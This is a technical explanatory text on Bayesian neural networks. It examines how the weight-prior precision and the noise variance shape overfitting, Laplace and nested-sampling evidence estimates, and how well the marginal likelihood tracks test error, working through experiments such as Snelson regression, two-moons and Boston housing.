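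The precision δ is used twice. During training it sets the weight decay, which shapes the curve and its response to small changes in the weights. It is then the precision of the Gaussian prior in the model linearised around that curve. Each point on the grid therefore has its own linear model, whose features come from the same 150 data points used to compute the evidence.

### The cost of fitting noise

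Suppose a training point lies 0.3 away from the curve, which is one standard deviation if the noise variance is 0.09. At σ² = 0.1, bending the curve to pass through the point raises the log likelihood by 0.3²/(2 × 0.1) = 0.45 nats (natural log units). But the bend needs larger weights, which raise the weight decay penalty by δ/2 times the increase in ‖w‖². The bend therefore improves the training objective only if ‖w‖² rises by less than about 1.4 at δ = 0.63, or by less than 9,000 at δ = 0.0001.

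The limit is 0.09/(σ²δ), so it depends on the noise variance as much as on the prior:

| σ² | δ = 100 | δ = 0.63 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 143 | 900,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 1.4 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.014 | 90 |

A network with one hidden layer can make a narrow bump from two tanh units that switch one after the other. With input weights of 50 and output weights of 0.2 and −0.2, the bump is 0.3 high and falls to 0.05 at a distance of 0.04 from its center, which is the spacing of 150 points spread evenly over an interval of length 6. The two input weights add 5,000 to ‖w‖². The resulting penalty is small enough for the bump to be worthwhile at δ = 0.0001, but far too large at δ = 0.63.

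A deeper network can produce steep curves with a smaller weight penalty. Five weights of about 2.2 in successive layers multiply to 50, but their squares sum to only 24. Because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, the network's slope cannot exceed the product of the largest stretching factors of its six weight layers. Doubling every weight multiplies this limit by 64 but the penalty by only 4.

A rise of 24 is still well above the limit of 1.4, but different bends can share the early layers, so fitting many points together raises ‖w‖² by less than the sum of the rises from fitting each one separately. Removing residuals of 0.3 at all 150 points would gain 67.5 nats, enough to offset the penalty on a total rise in ‖w‖² of about 214 at δ = 0.63, or 1.35 million at δ = 0.0001. With the weaker prior, the penalty hardly matters, and overfitting is limited mainly by the size of the network and how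 long the optimiser runs.

### Prior scale and network width

The scale of the input weights controls how wiggly a network's function is, as Neal's random functions showed, and the scale of the output weights controls how large it is. The output is a sum over the last hidden units, so with δ fixed, its prior variance grows in proportion to the number of units. To keep the output at the same scale as a layer widens, the standard deviation of the layer's outgoing weights has to shrink as one over the square root of the width, which means their precision δ has to grow in proportion to the width. With this scaling, the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the network becomes infinitely wide.

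Neal therefore uses different scales for different layers. In one example with two hidden layers of 100 units, the prior standard deviation is 4 for the input weights and 0.2 for the weights between the hidden layers. The corresponding precisions, 0.0625 and 25, differ by a factor of 400.

Immer used the same δ for every weight. The prior standard deviation of the output can reach 6.4 at δ = 0.63 and 510 at δ = 0.0001. With δ fixed, it also grows with the width of the network, so a δ that suits this network may be wrong for a wider one. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, adjust the prior for width. In their regression experiments, δ for the output weights rises 100-fold as the hidden layer grows from 20 to 2,000 units.

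### The settings with the highest evidence

The evidence was highest at δ = 0.63 and σ² = 0.1, very close to the settings with the best held-out plug-in score. The estimated noise variance was also close to the true value of 0.09. As expected, the training score favoured overfitted networks.

Immer plotted the predictions for three of the settings. The curve with the highest evidence followed the broad shape of the data without fitting individual points. The overfitted curve was much more complicated and followed the noise. The underfitted curve was too simple to match the function that generated the data. On this problem, a very weak prior clearly harmed the predictions, and both the evidence and the held-out score reflected this.

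### Choosing the noise variance as well

The weight decay coefficient in regression is σ²δ, so the MAP estimate depends on σ² and δ only through their product. The pair σ² = 0.1 and δ = 0.63 therefore gives the same MAP curve as σ² = 0.01 and δ = 6.3, or σ² = 1 and δ = 0.063. But the three pairs give different likelihoods, because σ² also sets the predicted spread of new points around the curve.

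The next table gives the expected held-out plug-in score for two extreme curves: the true function and a curve that passes through every training point. The true noise variance is 0.09, and the held-out data are new measurements at the training inputs.

| σ² | True function | Curve that copies the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −42.5 | −87.5 |
| 0.01 | −3.1 | −7.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.67 |
| 1 | −0.96 | −1.01 |
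| 10 | −2.07 | −2.08 |

At σ² = 0.1, copying the noise lowers the score by 0.45 per point. At σ² = 1, the same overfitting lowers it by only 0.045, because the model already allows for large errors. At σ² = 0.001 it lowers the score by 45, but even the true function scores −42.5 there. Over a grid this wide, the choice of σ² can affect the score far more than overfitting does. Immer's finding that the evidence and the held-out score agree on δ is therefore more surprising and informative than their agreement on σ².

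The evidence also has a built-in correction for noise that the curve has absorbed. In a linear model, setting the derivatives of the log evidence to zero gives

- σ² = (sum of squared residuals) / (N − t)
- δ = t / ‖ŵ‖²

where t is the effective number of weights, as in generalised cross-validation. For a network these equations are approximate, because they ignore the change in the linearised model as the settings change. Suppose that a fit to 150 points has t = 15. It absorbs about a tenth of the noise, so the average squared residual is about 0.081 when the true variance is 0.09. Dividing by 135 instead of 150 restores the value of 0.09.

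Maximising the training likelihood over σ² has no such correction. It sets σ² to the average squared residual, which goes to zero as the curve approaches the training points. If the curve already passes through all of them, lowering σ² from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the training log likelihood by 2.3 nats per point. It also multiplies the estimated curvatures by 100, which lowers the log evidence by up to 2.3 nats for each direction that the data determine. With 150 well-determined directions, this reduction cancels the whole gain.

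### How far the result goes

Immer trained one network per setting on one data set. A different random start can lead to a different MAP estimate, so small differences between neighbouring settings may come from the optimiser. The held-out score is also a single average of plug-in predictions, so wider error bars in the gap don't improve it, even though they are one of the main reasons to use a Bayesian neural network. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which δ gives the best posterior predictive.

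The evidence estimate covers only the region around one solution. It leaves out exact copies of that solution, which exist because reordering the 25 units in a layer, or flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, doesn't change the function. There are an enormous number of these copies, but as long as they are well separated, they add the same constant to the log evidence at every setting and don't move its peak. The estimate also leaves out solutions that represent different functions, and these could move the peak. Neal considers a Gaussian around one solution a poor description of the true posterior, which is far from Gaussian.

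An earlier experiment gives some support. In *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019) fitted a network with one hidden layer of 20 tanh units to 100 synthetic points, with only a few near the middle of the input range. Over 10 runs, the δ with the highest estimated evidence was close to the δ with the lowest test error. This held for both the Laplace approximation and a variational approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior by optimisation. The training error kept falling as δ decreased.

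Khan and colleagues repeated the test on 1,599 red wines, predicting each wine's quality score with a network of two hidden layers of 20 units each. They averaged the results over 20 splits of the data and varied δ, the noise level and the width one at a time. In each case, the setting with the highest evidence had a low test error.

These results make it less likely that Immer's finding was an accident of one data set, but the test was easier in one respect because Khan and colleagues measured mean squared error, which depends only on the curve. The curve depends only on the product σ²δ, so squared error can reveal a wrong product but not a wrong noise variance. Khan and colleagues also varied one setting at a time, which can't show whether the evidence identifies the best combination. Immer's grid tests both the noise variance and the combination, but without the repeated runs. Khan and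 colleagues noted that their findings still needed confirmation on larger networks.

### Why sampled networks predict badly

The Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian posterior as well as an evidence estimate. The obvious way to predict with this posterior is to draw weights from it, run the network with each draw and average the predictions. Immer did this with 1,000 draws, using the δ and σ² selected using the evidence. The mean prediction was inaccurate and the error bars were far too wide. The linearised network, with the same Gaussian and settings, gave an accurate mean and reasonable error bars.

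The sampled predictions are poor because they combine a Gaussian made for a linear model with a nonlinear network. Someone who saw only these samples could easily blame the prior, because weakening it widens the Gaussian and makes the predictions worse, as one would expect if small δ caused overfitting.

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to directions in weight space along which the linearised network doesn't change at any training input. The data cannot narrow the Gaussian in these directions, so its variance there stays at the prior value of 1/δ. Immer's network has at least 2,676 − 150 = 2,526 of them. At δ = 0.63, a random draw therefore lies about 63 away from the MAP estimate in weight space. If δ = t/‖ŵ‖² holds roughly, the MAP estimate is at most about 15 from zero, because t cannot exceed 150. The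 displacement is so large that the draw retains little of the trained network.

These moves have no effect on the linearised model's predictions at the training inputs, but in the real network this holds only while the moves are very small. Roy and colleagues use a network with two weights, f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU replaces negative values by zero. For positive x and w₂, the output is w₁w₂x. If both weights start at 1 and one rises by s while the other falls by s, the slope becomes 1 − s², so a step of s = 0.1 lowers it by 1%. But at δ = 0.63, one prior standard deviation in this direction is s = 0.89. A step of that size reduces the slope to about 0.2, while the linearised model still gives a slope of 1.

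In a second example, from *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) compared the approximation with the true posterior. They fitted a classifier with two weights to data whose label switches from 0 to 1 as x increases, then drew 100,000 samples from the true posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a simulation method that is exact in the limit of long runs. All the plausible slopes were positive. The Gaussian approximation was symmetric around the MAP estimate and extended to negative slopes, where the network reverses the labels. Averaging over draws that included these slopes blurred the predictions, while the linearised model came close to the HMC result.

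Three further findings speak against the prior as the cause:

- Immer and colleagues varied δ on small classification problems, and the linearised predictions beat the sampled ones at every value.
- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they chose δ separately for each method on validation data. Sampled networks still reached only 21.7% accuracy, against 81.4% for the linearised model and 80.9% for the MAP weights alone.
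- In the Snelson experiment, Immer also tried a variational method that draws networks during training and fits the Gaussian to how they behave. Sampled networks then predicted well, with the same δ and σ² as before.

Earlier work blamed the poor predictions on the low ratio of data points to weights. Immer rejected that explanation because the linearised model worked with only 150 points and more than 2,000 weights. Roy and colleagues found that sampled networks improved with more training data and the same number of weights, as one would expect if unconstrained directions cause the poor predictions. These findings are compatible. A shortage of data leaves many directions unconstrained, but this harms predictions at the training inputs only when the network is not linearised.

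Other approximations can also fail in ways that look like the effect of a bad prior. Sheinkman and Wade fitted wide networks with sigmoid units, using a variational approximation that treats all weights as independent. With 1,000 or more hidden units, the predictions reverted to those of the prior, regardless of the data. HMC did not have this problem with the same network and prior.

Predictions on the training data help distinguish overfitting from underfitting. An overfitted network predicts its training points very well, whereas networks sampled from a Gaussian that is too wide underfit and predict even those points badly. Linearising fixes the underfitting but not the overfitting, because in regression the linearised model's mean prediction is still the MAP curve.

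The distinction matters when checking the evidence against held-out data. If the held-out score comes from sampled networks, a large δ improves it simply by narrowing the Gaussian. At δ = 100, a draw in Immer's network moves about 5 in the unconstrained directions instead of 63. The prior with the highest evidence may then seem too weak even when its δ gives the better curve.

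## A network on the two-moons classification data

In classification, larger weights can keep improving a network's fit, because the probability of a correct label can always move closer to 1. In regression, they bring no further gain once the curve passes through every training point. This difference changes how a weak prior harms the network and how the evidence behaves as δ shrinks.

Immer ran a classification counterpart of the Snelson experiment on the two-moons data, a standard test problem with two inputs and two classes. Each class forms a crescent, and noise mixes the classes near the boundary. The network again had five hidden layers of 25 tanh units, with 2,701 weights because of the extra input. The data consisted of 150 training points and 1,000 test points. A Bernoulli likelihood has no noise variance, so δ was the only setting to choose, and Immer trained a separate network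 at each of a range of values from 0.01 to 100.

### Which values of δ did well

The training log likelihood rose towards its maximum of zero as δ fell. These overfitted networks had lower estimated evidence and lower held-out plug-in scores than networks with a moderate prior. The evidence was highest at δ = 0.13.

Immer plotted the predictions for three settings. The overfitted network made almost no training errors, but only by using a very intricate boundary between the classes. The underfitted network had a straight boundary. The network with the highest marginal likelihood had a boundary that followed the crescents, with a zone of uncertainty around it that grew wider farther from the data.

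The thesis gives two ranges for the good values of δ. In the text, the evidence is near its best between 0.02 and 2, which matches a plateau in the held-out score, but the plot's caption gives the range as 0.3 to 2. The chosen value of 0.13 is only in the first range.

The difference affects how much the experiment shows. If the plateau reaches down to 0.02, the evidence peak is well inside it, but the only weak priors that did worse are between 0.02 and 0.01, where the experiment stops. If the plateau ends at 0.3, the experiment covers a wide range of harmful priors, but the evidence peak is among them, at a δ less than half of what it should be. The text's range is more plausible because it contains the chosen value. In that case the experiment barely tests very weak priors, whereas the regression grid went down to δ = 0.0001.

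### Why the weights keep growing

The smallest example has one weight w and one training point, with x = 1 and label 1. The model gives this label the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)), which increases with w forever. Only the prior keeps the weight finite. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives the MAP estimate:

1 − p = δŵ

The next table shows the solution and the plug-in scores for two new points at x = 1, one with the training label and one with the opposite label.

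| δ | MAP weight | Score, same label | Score, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.51 | −0.91 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | −0.03 | −3.39 |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | −0.0007 | −7.23 |
| 0.000001 | 11.38 | −0.00001 | −11.38 |

If 5% of new labels are the opposite of the training label, the average plug-in score is −0.53 at δ = 1, −0.20 at δ = 0.01 and −0.57 at δ = 0.000001. The accuracy is 95% in every case, so the weak prior lowers the score only by making the network overconfident.

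Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, studied linear classifiers with many weights on separable training data, meaning that some setting of the weights labels every training point correctly. They proved that as δ goes to zero, the length of the MAP weight vector grows without limit, but its direction converges. A point's margin is its output when the weight vector has length 1, counted as positive if the label is right. The limiting direction maximizes the smallest margin, which is also the solution of a support vector machine. This happens because a correctly labelled point with a large output adds about exp(−output) to the loss. As the weights grow, the point with the smallest margin accounts for nearly all of the loss, so the optimum depends on that point.

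If the smallest margin is γ, the length of the weight vector grows roughly as log(1/δ)/γ. The log loss on a test point that lies on the wrong side of the boundary by the same margin γ therefore rises by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold cut in δ. The predicted labels stop changing, so the accuracy levels off, though not necessarily at a good value. Rosset and colleagues expected moderate regularisation to predict better and cited experiments that support this, but they also noted that maximising the margin often gives reasonable classifiers.

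The theorem covers models that are linear in their weights, such as the output layer of Immer's network with the hidden units held fixed. Each tanh unit gives a value between −1 and 1, so for an output of 10, the absolute values of the 25 output weights and the bias must sum to at least 10. The smallest possible increase in ‖w‖² is 3.8. At δ = 100, this gives a penalty of 192 nats, more than the 104 nats that the network could gain over guessing on all 150 points. At δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 nats.

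A network can also separate the data by bending its boundary around mislabelled points. In the regression example, bending the curve to reach a point 0.3 away raised the log likelihood by 0.45 nats, regardless of the rest of the network. In classification, the gain depends on the network's confidence. A mislabelled training point lowers the log likelihood by about 2 nats where the output is 2, and by about 10 nats where it is 10. A weak prior therefore has two effects that reinforce each other. Larger outputs increase the penalty for each remaining training error, and once the boundary has moved to remove the errors, the likelihood no longer penalizes larger outputs.

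### The limit of the exact evidence

The plug-in score can fall without limit as δ shrinks, but the exact evidence usually cannot. To see why, write each weight as u/√δ, where u comes from a Gaussian with variance 1, and write sₙ = 1 for a point of class 1 and sₙ = −1 for a point of class 0. The evidence is then an average over u:

p(D | δ) = average of Πₙ 1/(1 + exp(−sₙ f(xₙ; u/√δ)))

As δ goes to zero, nearly every tanh unit saturates at −1 or 1, and the output grows in proportion to 1/√δ. Each factor in the product tends to 1 if the random network gives the point the right label, and to 0 if it gives the wrong one. The whole product tends to 1 if the network gets all N labels right and to 0 otherwise. Its average tends to

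p(D | δ) → P = the probability that a random network labels the whole training set correctly

For 150 points P may be tiny, but it is fixed, so once the evidence is close to P, reducing δ further barely changes the evidence. In regression, the exact log evidence fell without limit because a network drawn from a very wide prior almost never passes close to the targets. Classification differs because a label only requires the output to have the right sign.

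The evidence does go to zero if no network can produce the labels, for example when two training points have the same inputs and opposite labels. A network then gives both labels a reasonable probability only if its output at that input is close to zero. The prior probability of such an output is proportional to √δ, so each tenfold reduction in δ lowers the log evidence by 1.15, the same drop as for a well-determined weight in regression.

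As δ shrinks, the posterior similarly approaches the prior restricted to the networks that label every training point correctly. In this limit, the posterior predictive probability of a new label is the share of these networks that produce it. The penalty for a new point is therefore limited as long as some of these networks label it correctly. So under exact inference, the evidence and the posterior predictive score both normally level off as δ shrinks. Immer compared a Laplace estimate of the evidence with a plug-in score, and neither has to level off.

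### Predicting test error from the chance of fitting the labels

The probability P also appears in a theorem about test error. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, considered networks drawn from the posterior that assigns probability only to networks with no training errors, which is the δ → 0 posterior described above. If ε is the error rate of such a network on new data, then

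−log(1 − ε) < [log(1/P) + log N + log(1/a) + log(1/b)] / (N − 1)

Here a is the probability of an unlucky training set, and b is the probability of an unlucky draw from the posterior. The theorem assumes that the prior allows a function that gives every true label, so it does not strictly apply when the labels are noisy.

If N = 150, a = b = 0.05, and one random network in e³⁰ fits all the labels, the bound limits the error rate to 24%. If random networks do no better than coin flips, P is 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and the bound is 54%, which is useless for two classes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains the idea behind such bounds, which is that we can expect lower error on new data if the prior favours functions that match the data we have.

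P can track the test error because the log evidence is a sum of log predictive probabilities, one for each label given the labels before it. When errors are rare and spread evenly over the inputs, each term is roughly minus the error rate at that sample size. If the error rate falls as a power of the sample size, ε ≈ k·N^(−α), adding up the terms gives

log(1/P) ≈ k·N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

Dividing by N shows that the bound approaches ε/(1 − α) for large N. With α = 0.5, it is about twice the true error.

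Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image data sets, each reduced to two classes. They trained every network until it made no training errors, and estimated P from a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide random network. The results followed the test error in several respects:

- The bound rose as they corrupted more of the training labels, and it ranked the data sets in the right order.
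- It fell with the size of the training set at about the same rate as the error.
- On a set of 1,000 images of Japanese characters, it correctly ranked three ways of combining neighbouring image features: averaging them was best, taking the largest was second and not combining them was worst.
- Among modern architectures trained on 15,000 images, the bound and the error were clearly correlated, although the differences in error were small.

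These results support using a form of the evidence to compare architectures and data sets, but they offer little guidance on choosing δ. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the size of the output but not its sign. P is therefore the same for every δ, although the plug-in score can change a great deal. Valle-Pérez and Louis also note that their bound cannot capture the effects of network width or the choice of optimiser. Lotfi and colleagues accept the formal link between the evidence and such bounds but deny that it justifies choosing models or prior settings by the evidence. An upper bound only limits how high a model's error can be, so a model with a worse bound can still have the lower error.

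### Why the Laplace estimate keeps falling

In regression, the Laplace estimate is the exact evidence of the linearised network, because a linear model with Gaussian noise has a Gaussian posterior. In classification, the linearised network's posterior isn't Gaussian, so the estimate has an additional error that was absent in the Snelson experiment.

The example with one weight and one point shows the error clearly. Positive and negative weights are equally likely under the prior, and the probabilities of label 1 at w and −w add up to 1. The exact evidence is therefore ½ for every δ, and its logarithm is −0.69. The Laplace estimate is

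log p − (δ/2)ŵ² − ½ log(1 + c/δ), with c = p(1 − p)

Since 1 − p = δŵ, the ratio c/δ equals pŵ, so the last term grows in size with the MAP weight ŵ. The first two terms tend to zero as δ shrinks, so the estimate falls without limit. It falls very slowly because ŵ grows only as the logarithm of 1/δ. Cutting δ from 0.0001 to 0.000001 lowers the estimate by 0.20, whereas in regression the same cut lowers it by 2.3 for each well-determined direction.

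The estimate is wrong because the true posterior is lopsided. The likelihood removes the negative half of the prior and leaves the positive half almost unchanged. At δ = 0.000001, the true posterior has a mean weight of about 800 and puts 0.06% of its probability on negative weights. The MAP weight is 11.4, at the edge of this distribution. The Laplace Gaussian is centred there with a standard deviation of 284, so it puts 48% of its probability on negative weights, which give the wrong label.

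Real data sets also contain noisy labels, and for these the exact evidence does depend on δ. An example is a linear classifier with one weight and a bias, both with precision δ, and two nearby training points, x = 0 with label 1 and x = 0.01 with label 0. The table compares this conflicting pair with the single point.

| δ | Single point, exact | Single point, Laplace | Conflicting pair, exact | Conflicting pair, Laplace |
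|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.58 | −1.59 |
| 0.01 | −0.69 | −0.81 | −3.24 | −3.35 |
| 0.0001 | −0.69 | −1.06 | −5.45 | −5.59 |
| 0.000001 | −0.69 | −1.26 | −6.41 | −6.71 |

For the pair, the exact log evidence levels off at −6.44, because a random classifier has a probability of about 0.0016 of changing sign between the two points in the required order. Before that, the exact evidence does fall, because a classifier drawn from a wide prior is usually confident about both points and gives them the same label, so it is very unlikely to produce the conflicting labels. The Laplace estimate exaggerates this fall only slightly.

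Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, found the same kind of error on real data. They compared Laplace, expectation propagation (EP) and HMC sampling on a Gaussian process classifier, where the prior variance of the function corresponds to v = 1/δ. EP fits a Gaussian by matching the mean and variance of the posterior one data point at a time. Laplace and EP gave very similar results when the prior variance was below about 1. With larger variances they differed, and EP agreed closely with sampling.

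One of their tasks was to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, with 767 training images. The log evidence reached about −92 under both EP and sampling, but only about −100 under Laplace. The Laplace predictions were also too cautious. For one image, Laplace gave a probability of about 18% that it was a 5, while EP gave less than 0.1%. Yet on this task and one other, all three methods gave high evidence at settings that also predicted well on test data. Because this held even for the sampling estimates, it supports using the evidence itself as a guide to test performance.

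Agreement between a Laplace evidence estimate and Laplace predictions is weaker support, because the same error can affect both. In *Nested Expectation Propagation for Gaussian Process Classification with a Multinomial Probit Likelihood* (2012), another test on handwritten digits, the Laplace evidence favoured smaller prior variances, and the Laplace predictions were poor where the variance was large. A wide prior then does badly on both measures, partly because the Laplace approximation is poor for wide priors. Good predictions do not validate an evidence estimate either, since *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) found methods that predicted well but estimated the evidence poorly.

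### Solutions that the estimate leaves out

The Laplace estimate can also be too low because it covers only one solution. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose data have mean sin(w) and variance 1, and whose prior on w is uniform between −α and α. The sine repeats every 2π, so any value of w that fits the data has equally good copies spaced 2π apart. Doubling α halves the prior density at each solution but doubles the number of solutions, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate halves, because it uses the lower density but still includes only one solution. At α = 10π the prior covers ten periods, so the log estimate is too low by at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3 if a Gaussian approximates the posterior well around each solution.

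In the sine example, a wider prior allows solutions that a narrow one excludes. Similarly, a network with a weak prior can separate noisy training data with many different intricate boundaries, but the marginal likelihood estimate accounts for only the one the optimiser found.

### How much of the fall is genuine

In the two-moons experiment, both the shape of the posterior and the missing solutions make the Laplace estimate penalize weak priors too much. The table gives a rough idea of the first effect over the range that Immer tested, from δ = 1 to δ = 0.01. The estimate for a single point falls by 0.11, although the exact evidence doesn't change. For a conflicting pair, the exact log evidence falls by 1.66, so about 15 separate directions in weight space, each with an error of 0.11, would match the genuine fall from one such pair. If all 150 points acted as separate directions, the error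 would be 17 nats, but points in the same crescent mostly determine the same weights. With noisy labels near the boundary, the genuine fall is probably larger than the error.

This comparison uses linear classifiers and leaves out the missing solutions. Those solutions could have a much larger effect, because nobody knows how many more ways a network with 2,701 weights can separate the data at δ = 0.01 than at δ = 0.13. The evidence could therefore peak at a weaker prior than Immer's estimate suggests. The exact evidence must also be nearly flat below some value of δ, where any further fall in the Laplace estimate comes from the approximation alone. Finding that value, or the true peak, would require an evidence estimate that covers the whole posterior of the same network.

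## Small networks whose evidence was computed by sampling

The evidence estimates for the Snelson and two-moons networks use only the posterior around a single solution. When such an estimate agrees with held-out performance, the agreement could come from the evidence itself or from the approximation. Sampling methods can help distinguish these explanations because they explore the whole posterior, but the computation they require has kept the networks small.

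### Shared and separate precisions

*A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) compared the evidence of small networks with their error on new data. One task was to predict the position of a robot arm from its joint angles. For models that suited the problem, higher evidence correlated with better generalisation.

MacKay's companion paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, plots the results of a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest test error, but evidence correlated extremely well with test error. The correlation was much weaker when MacKay forced all the weights to share one prior precision δ.

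In the robot arm problem, converting the joint angles from radians to degrees multiplies the inputs by 57, so the input weights must be 57 times smaller to give the same function, while the output weights stay the same. A shared δ can't adjust to this change because it also applies to the output weights. MacKay therefore used one δ for the weights into the hidden units, one for the hidden biases, and one for the output weights and biases.

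MacKay regarded a poor correlation between the evidence and test error as a sign that the model could be improved. This is useful advice, but it makes the case for the evidence hard to test, because every failure can be blamed on the model. Detecting a poor correlation also requires test data, which the evidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

MacKay acknowledged that no theory yet linked the evidence to generalisation. For comparison, he considered the generalised prediction error of John Moody, which estimates the error on new data from the training error and the effective number of weights t. Both scores add a penalty to the training misfit. In units of log likelihood, Moody's penalty is t. With δ at its evidence peak, and under an assumption about how the curvatures grow with the data, the evidence penalty is roughly

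½[t log(N/t) + t]

With t = 10, this is 16.5 for 100 data points and 39.5 for 10,000, while Moody's penalty stays at 10. The evidence therefore penalises each well-determined weight more heavily as the data set grows. A different weakness of Moody's score is its assumption that new inputs coincide with the training inputs, which MacKay thought unsafe for over-flexible networks.

### How nested sampling works

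MacKay still computed the evidence from a Gaussian around each solution. Nested sampling avoids the Gaussian. It turns the integral over all the weights into a sum over a single quantity, the share of the prior in which the likelihood exceeds a given value. With 1,000 points, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 settings of the weights from the prior. These are the live points.
2. Discard the live point with the lowest likelihood. The region with a higher likelihood than this point holds, on average, 1,000/1,001 of the prior probability that was left before.
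3. Multiply the discarded point's likelihood by the prior probability just removed, and add the result to a running total.
4. Draw a replacement from the prior, accepting only weights with a higher likelihood than the discarded point.
5. Repeat until the remaining live points could add almost nothing to the total, which is then the estimate of the evidence.

Halving the remaining prior probability takes about 693 steps. The discarded points, weighted by their contributions to the evidence, are also samples from the posterior, so the same run also gives the predictions.

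A weak prior makes the run longer, because the posterior occupies a smaller share of the prior. The number of steps needed to reach the posterior is roughly the number of live points times the KL divergence from posterior to prior. In the one-weight example with posterior 1 ± 0.1, that is about 2,300 steps at δ = 1 and 6,400 at δ = 0.0001. The typical error of the log evidence rises from about 0.05 to 0.08. These errors are small, but the estimates are valid only if step 4 gives independent draws, which is hard to achieve with many weights.

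### Predicting Boston house prices

Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020), in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*, applied nested sampling with 1,000 live points to the Boston housing data, which has 506 records with 13 inputs and one output. They scaled every variable to have mean 0 and variance 1, then randomly split the records into training and test halves ten times. They compared 49 combinations of architecture, activation function and prior. The networks had up to four hidden layers and 121 weights, including biases. The most elaborate model also had 35 prior and noise settings to sample, for a total of 156 unknowns.

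In some models, Javid and colleagues fixed both δ and the noise variance σ² at 1. In others, they gave them their own priors and sampled them together with the weights, so the reported evidence averages over their values instead of using the best ones. They tried this with one δ for the whole network, with two per layer (one for the weights and one for the biases), and with a separate δ for the weights from each input or hidden unit. The test score was the squared error of the prediction averaged over the posterior, which doesn't depend on how good the error bars are.

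Sampling also removed a difficulty in comparing architectures. Reordering the units within a layer produces exact copies of each solution, and the number of copies depends on the architecture. A network with a single layer of two units has two copies of each solution, while one with four layers of four units has 331,776. Javid and colleagues required the biases in each layer to be in order, and adjusted the prior so that the constraint did not change the evidence. An estimate that covered only one copy would be too low by 0.7 nats for the small network and by 12.7 nats for the large one.

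The networks with hidden layers formed three clusters, shown here with the linear models for comparison.

| Model | Log evidence | Test squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed scales | −294 | 0.34 |
| Linear, learned scales | −209 to −201 | 0.34 |
| tanh, fixed scales | around −290 | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| ReLU, fixed scales | around −280 | 0.22 to 0.26 |
| tanh, learned scales | −151 to −105 | 0.18 to 0.22 |

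In all three clusters, the evidence and the test error agree. ReLU networks beat tanh networks of the same shape on both measures in nearly every case, and learning the scales improved both for every tanh architecture. Javid and colleagues concluded that the evidence can measure generalisation from the training data alone, and that where it doesn't, the model needs improvement.

### The effect of the noise variance

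Most of the gap in log evidence between models with fixed scales and those with learned scales comes from the noise variance. With σ² fixed at 1, even a network that passed through all 253 training points would have a log likelihood of only −232, so no prior on the weights could bring the fixed-scale models near the −151 to −105 of the learned-scale models. The gap need have little to do with the predicted values, since learning the scales of the linear models raised their log evidence by 85 to 93 nats but left their squared error at 0.34.

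Fixing the noise variance at 1 was a poor choice because the scaled prices themselves have a variance of 1. Javid and colleagues give the preferred σ for one network as about 3.4, but this is probably 1/σ, since similar networks had training errors of about 0.09, which imply a σ of 0.3. The fixed models therefore assumed a noise variance about eleven times too large.

This also explains why Javid and colleagues found no trend between evidence and test error among fixed-scale networks of different sizes. In the ReLU cluster, a network with one layer of two units had a log evidence of −278.7 and a test error of 0.253. A network with two layers of four units had a lower log evidence, −281.9, but also a lower test error, 0.231. Lowering the mean squared error on 253 training points by 0.02 raises the log likelihood by only 2.5 nats at σ² = 1, and the Occam penalty of a larger network can easily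 exceed that. At σ² = 0.09, the same improvement raises the log likelihood by 28 nats.

With learned scales, the evidence rose quickly with network size and then declined slowly, and the test error roughly mirrored it. Javid and colleagues judged the correlation between evidence and test error from scatter plots and gave no coefficients. They found it stronger with separate precisions for each layer than with one for the whole network. This supports MacKay's earlier finding without relying on a Gaussian approximation.

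But networks with very different evidence could still have similar errors. The next table compares two networks with separate precisions for each layer.

| Hidden units | Training error | Test error | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.209 | −141 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.049 | 0.204 | −120 |

The larger network has less than half the training error of the smaller one and 21 nats more evidence, but almost the same test error. Its held-out log likelihood could be worse. If the noise variance equaled the training error and there were no other uncertainty, the held-out log likelihood would be about −0.76 for the smaller network and −1.48 for the larger one, because the larger one would be overconfident. The posterior predictive also includes uncertainty about the weights, which should reduce this difference, but squared error isn't enough to determine by how much.

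The model with the highest log evidence, about −105, had one layer of eight units and a separate δ for each input or hidden unit. An ensemble made up almost entirely of this network had a test error of 0.191. The single network with the lowest test error, 0.179, had a log evidence about 10 nats lower. This is only a hint that evidence and test error disagree, because each test score has a standard error of about 0.007 or 0.008. The evidence figures are also uncertain because Javid and colleagues averaged the evidence over the ten splits before taking its logarithm, so one or two splits with high evidence can dominate the result.

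### How weak the priors were

Javid and colleagues did not vary δ over a range, so their experiment doesn't show what happens as the prior becomes very weak. The Bayesian networks with fixed scales probably underfit. For the four largest tanh networks, their test error was about 0.27, compared with 0.23 to 0.25 for ordinary training with no weight decay. Setting σ² and δ to 1 seems to have restrained these networks too much, and a weaker prior or a smaller noise variance would have helped.

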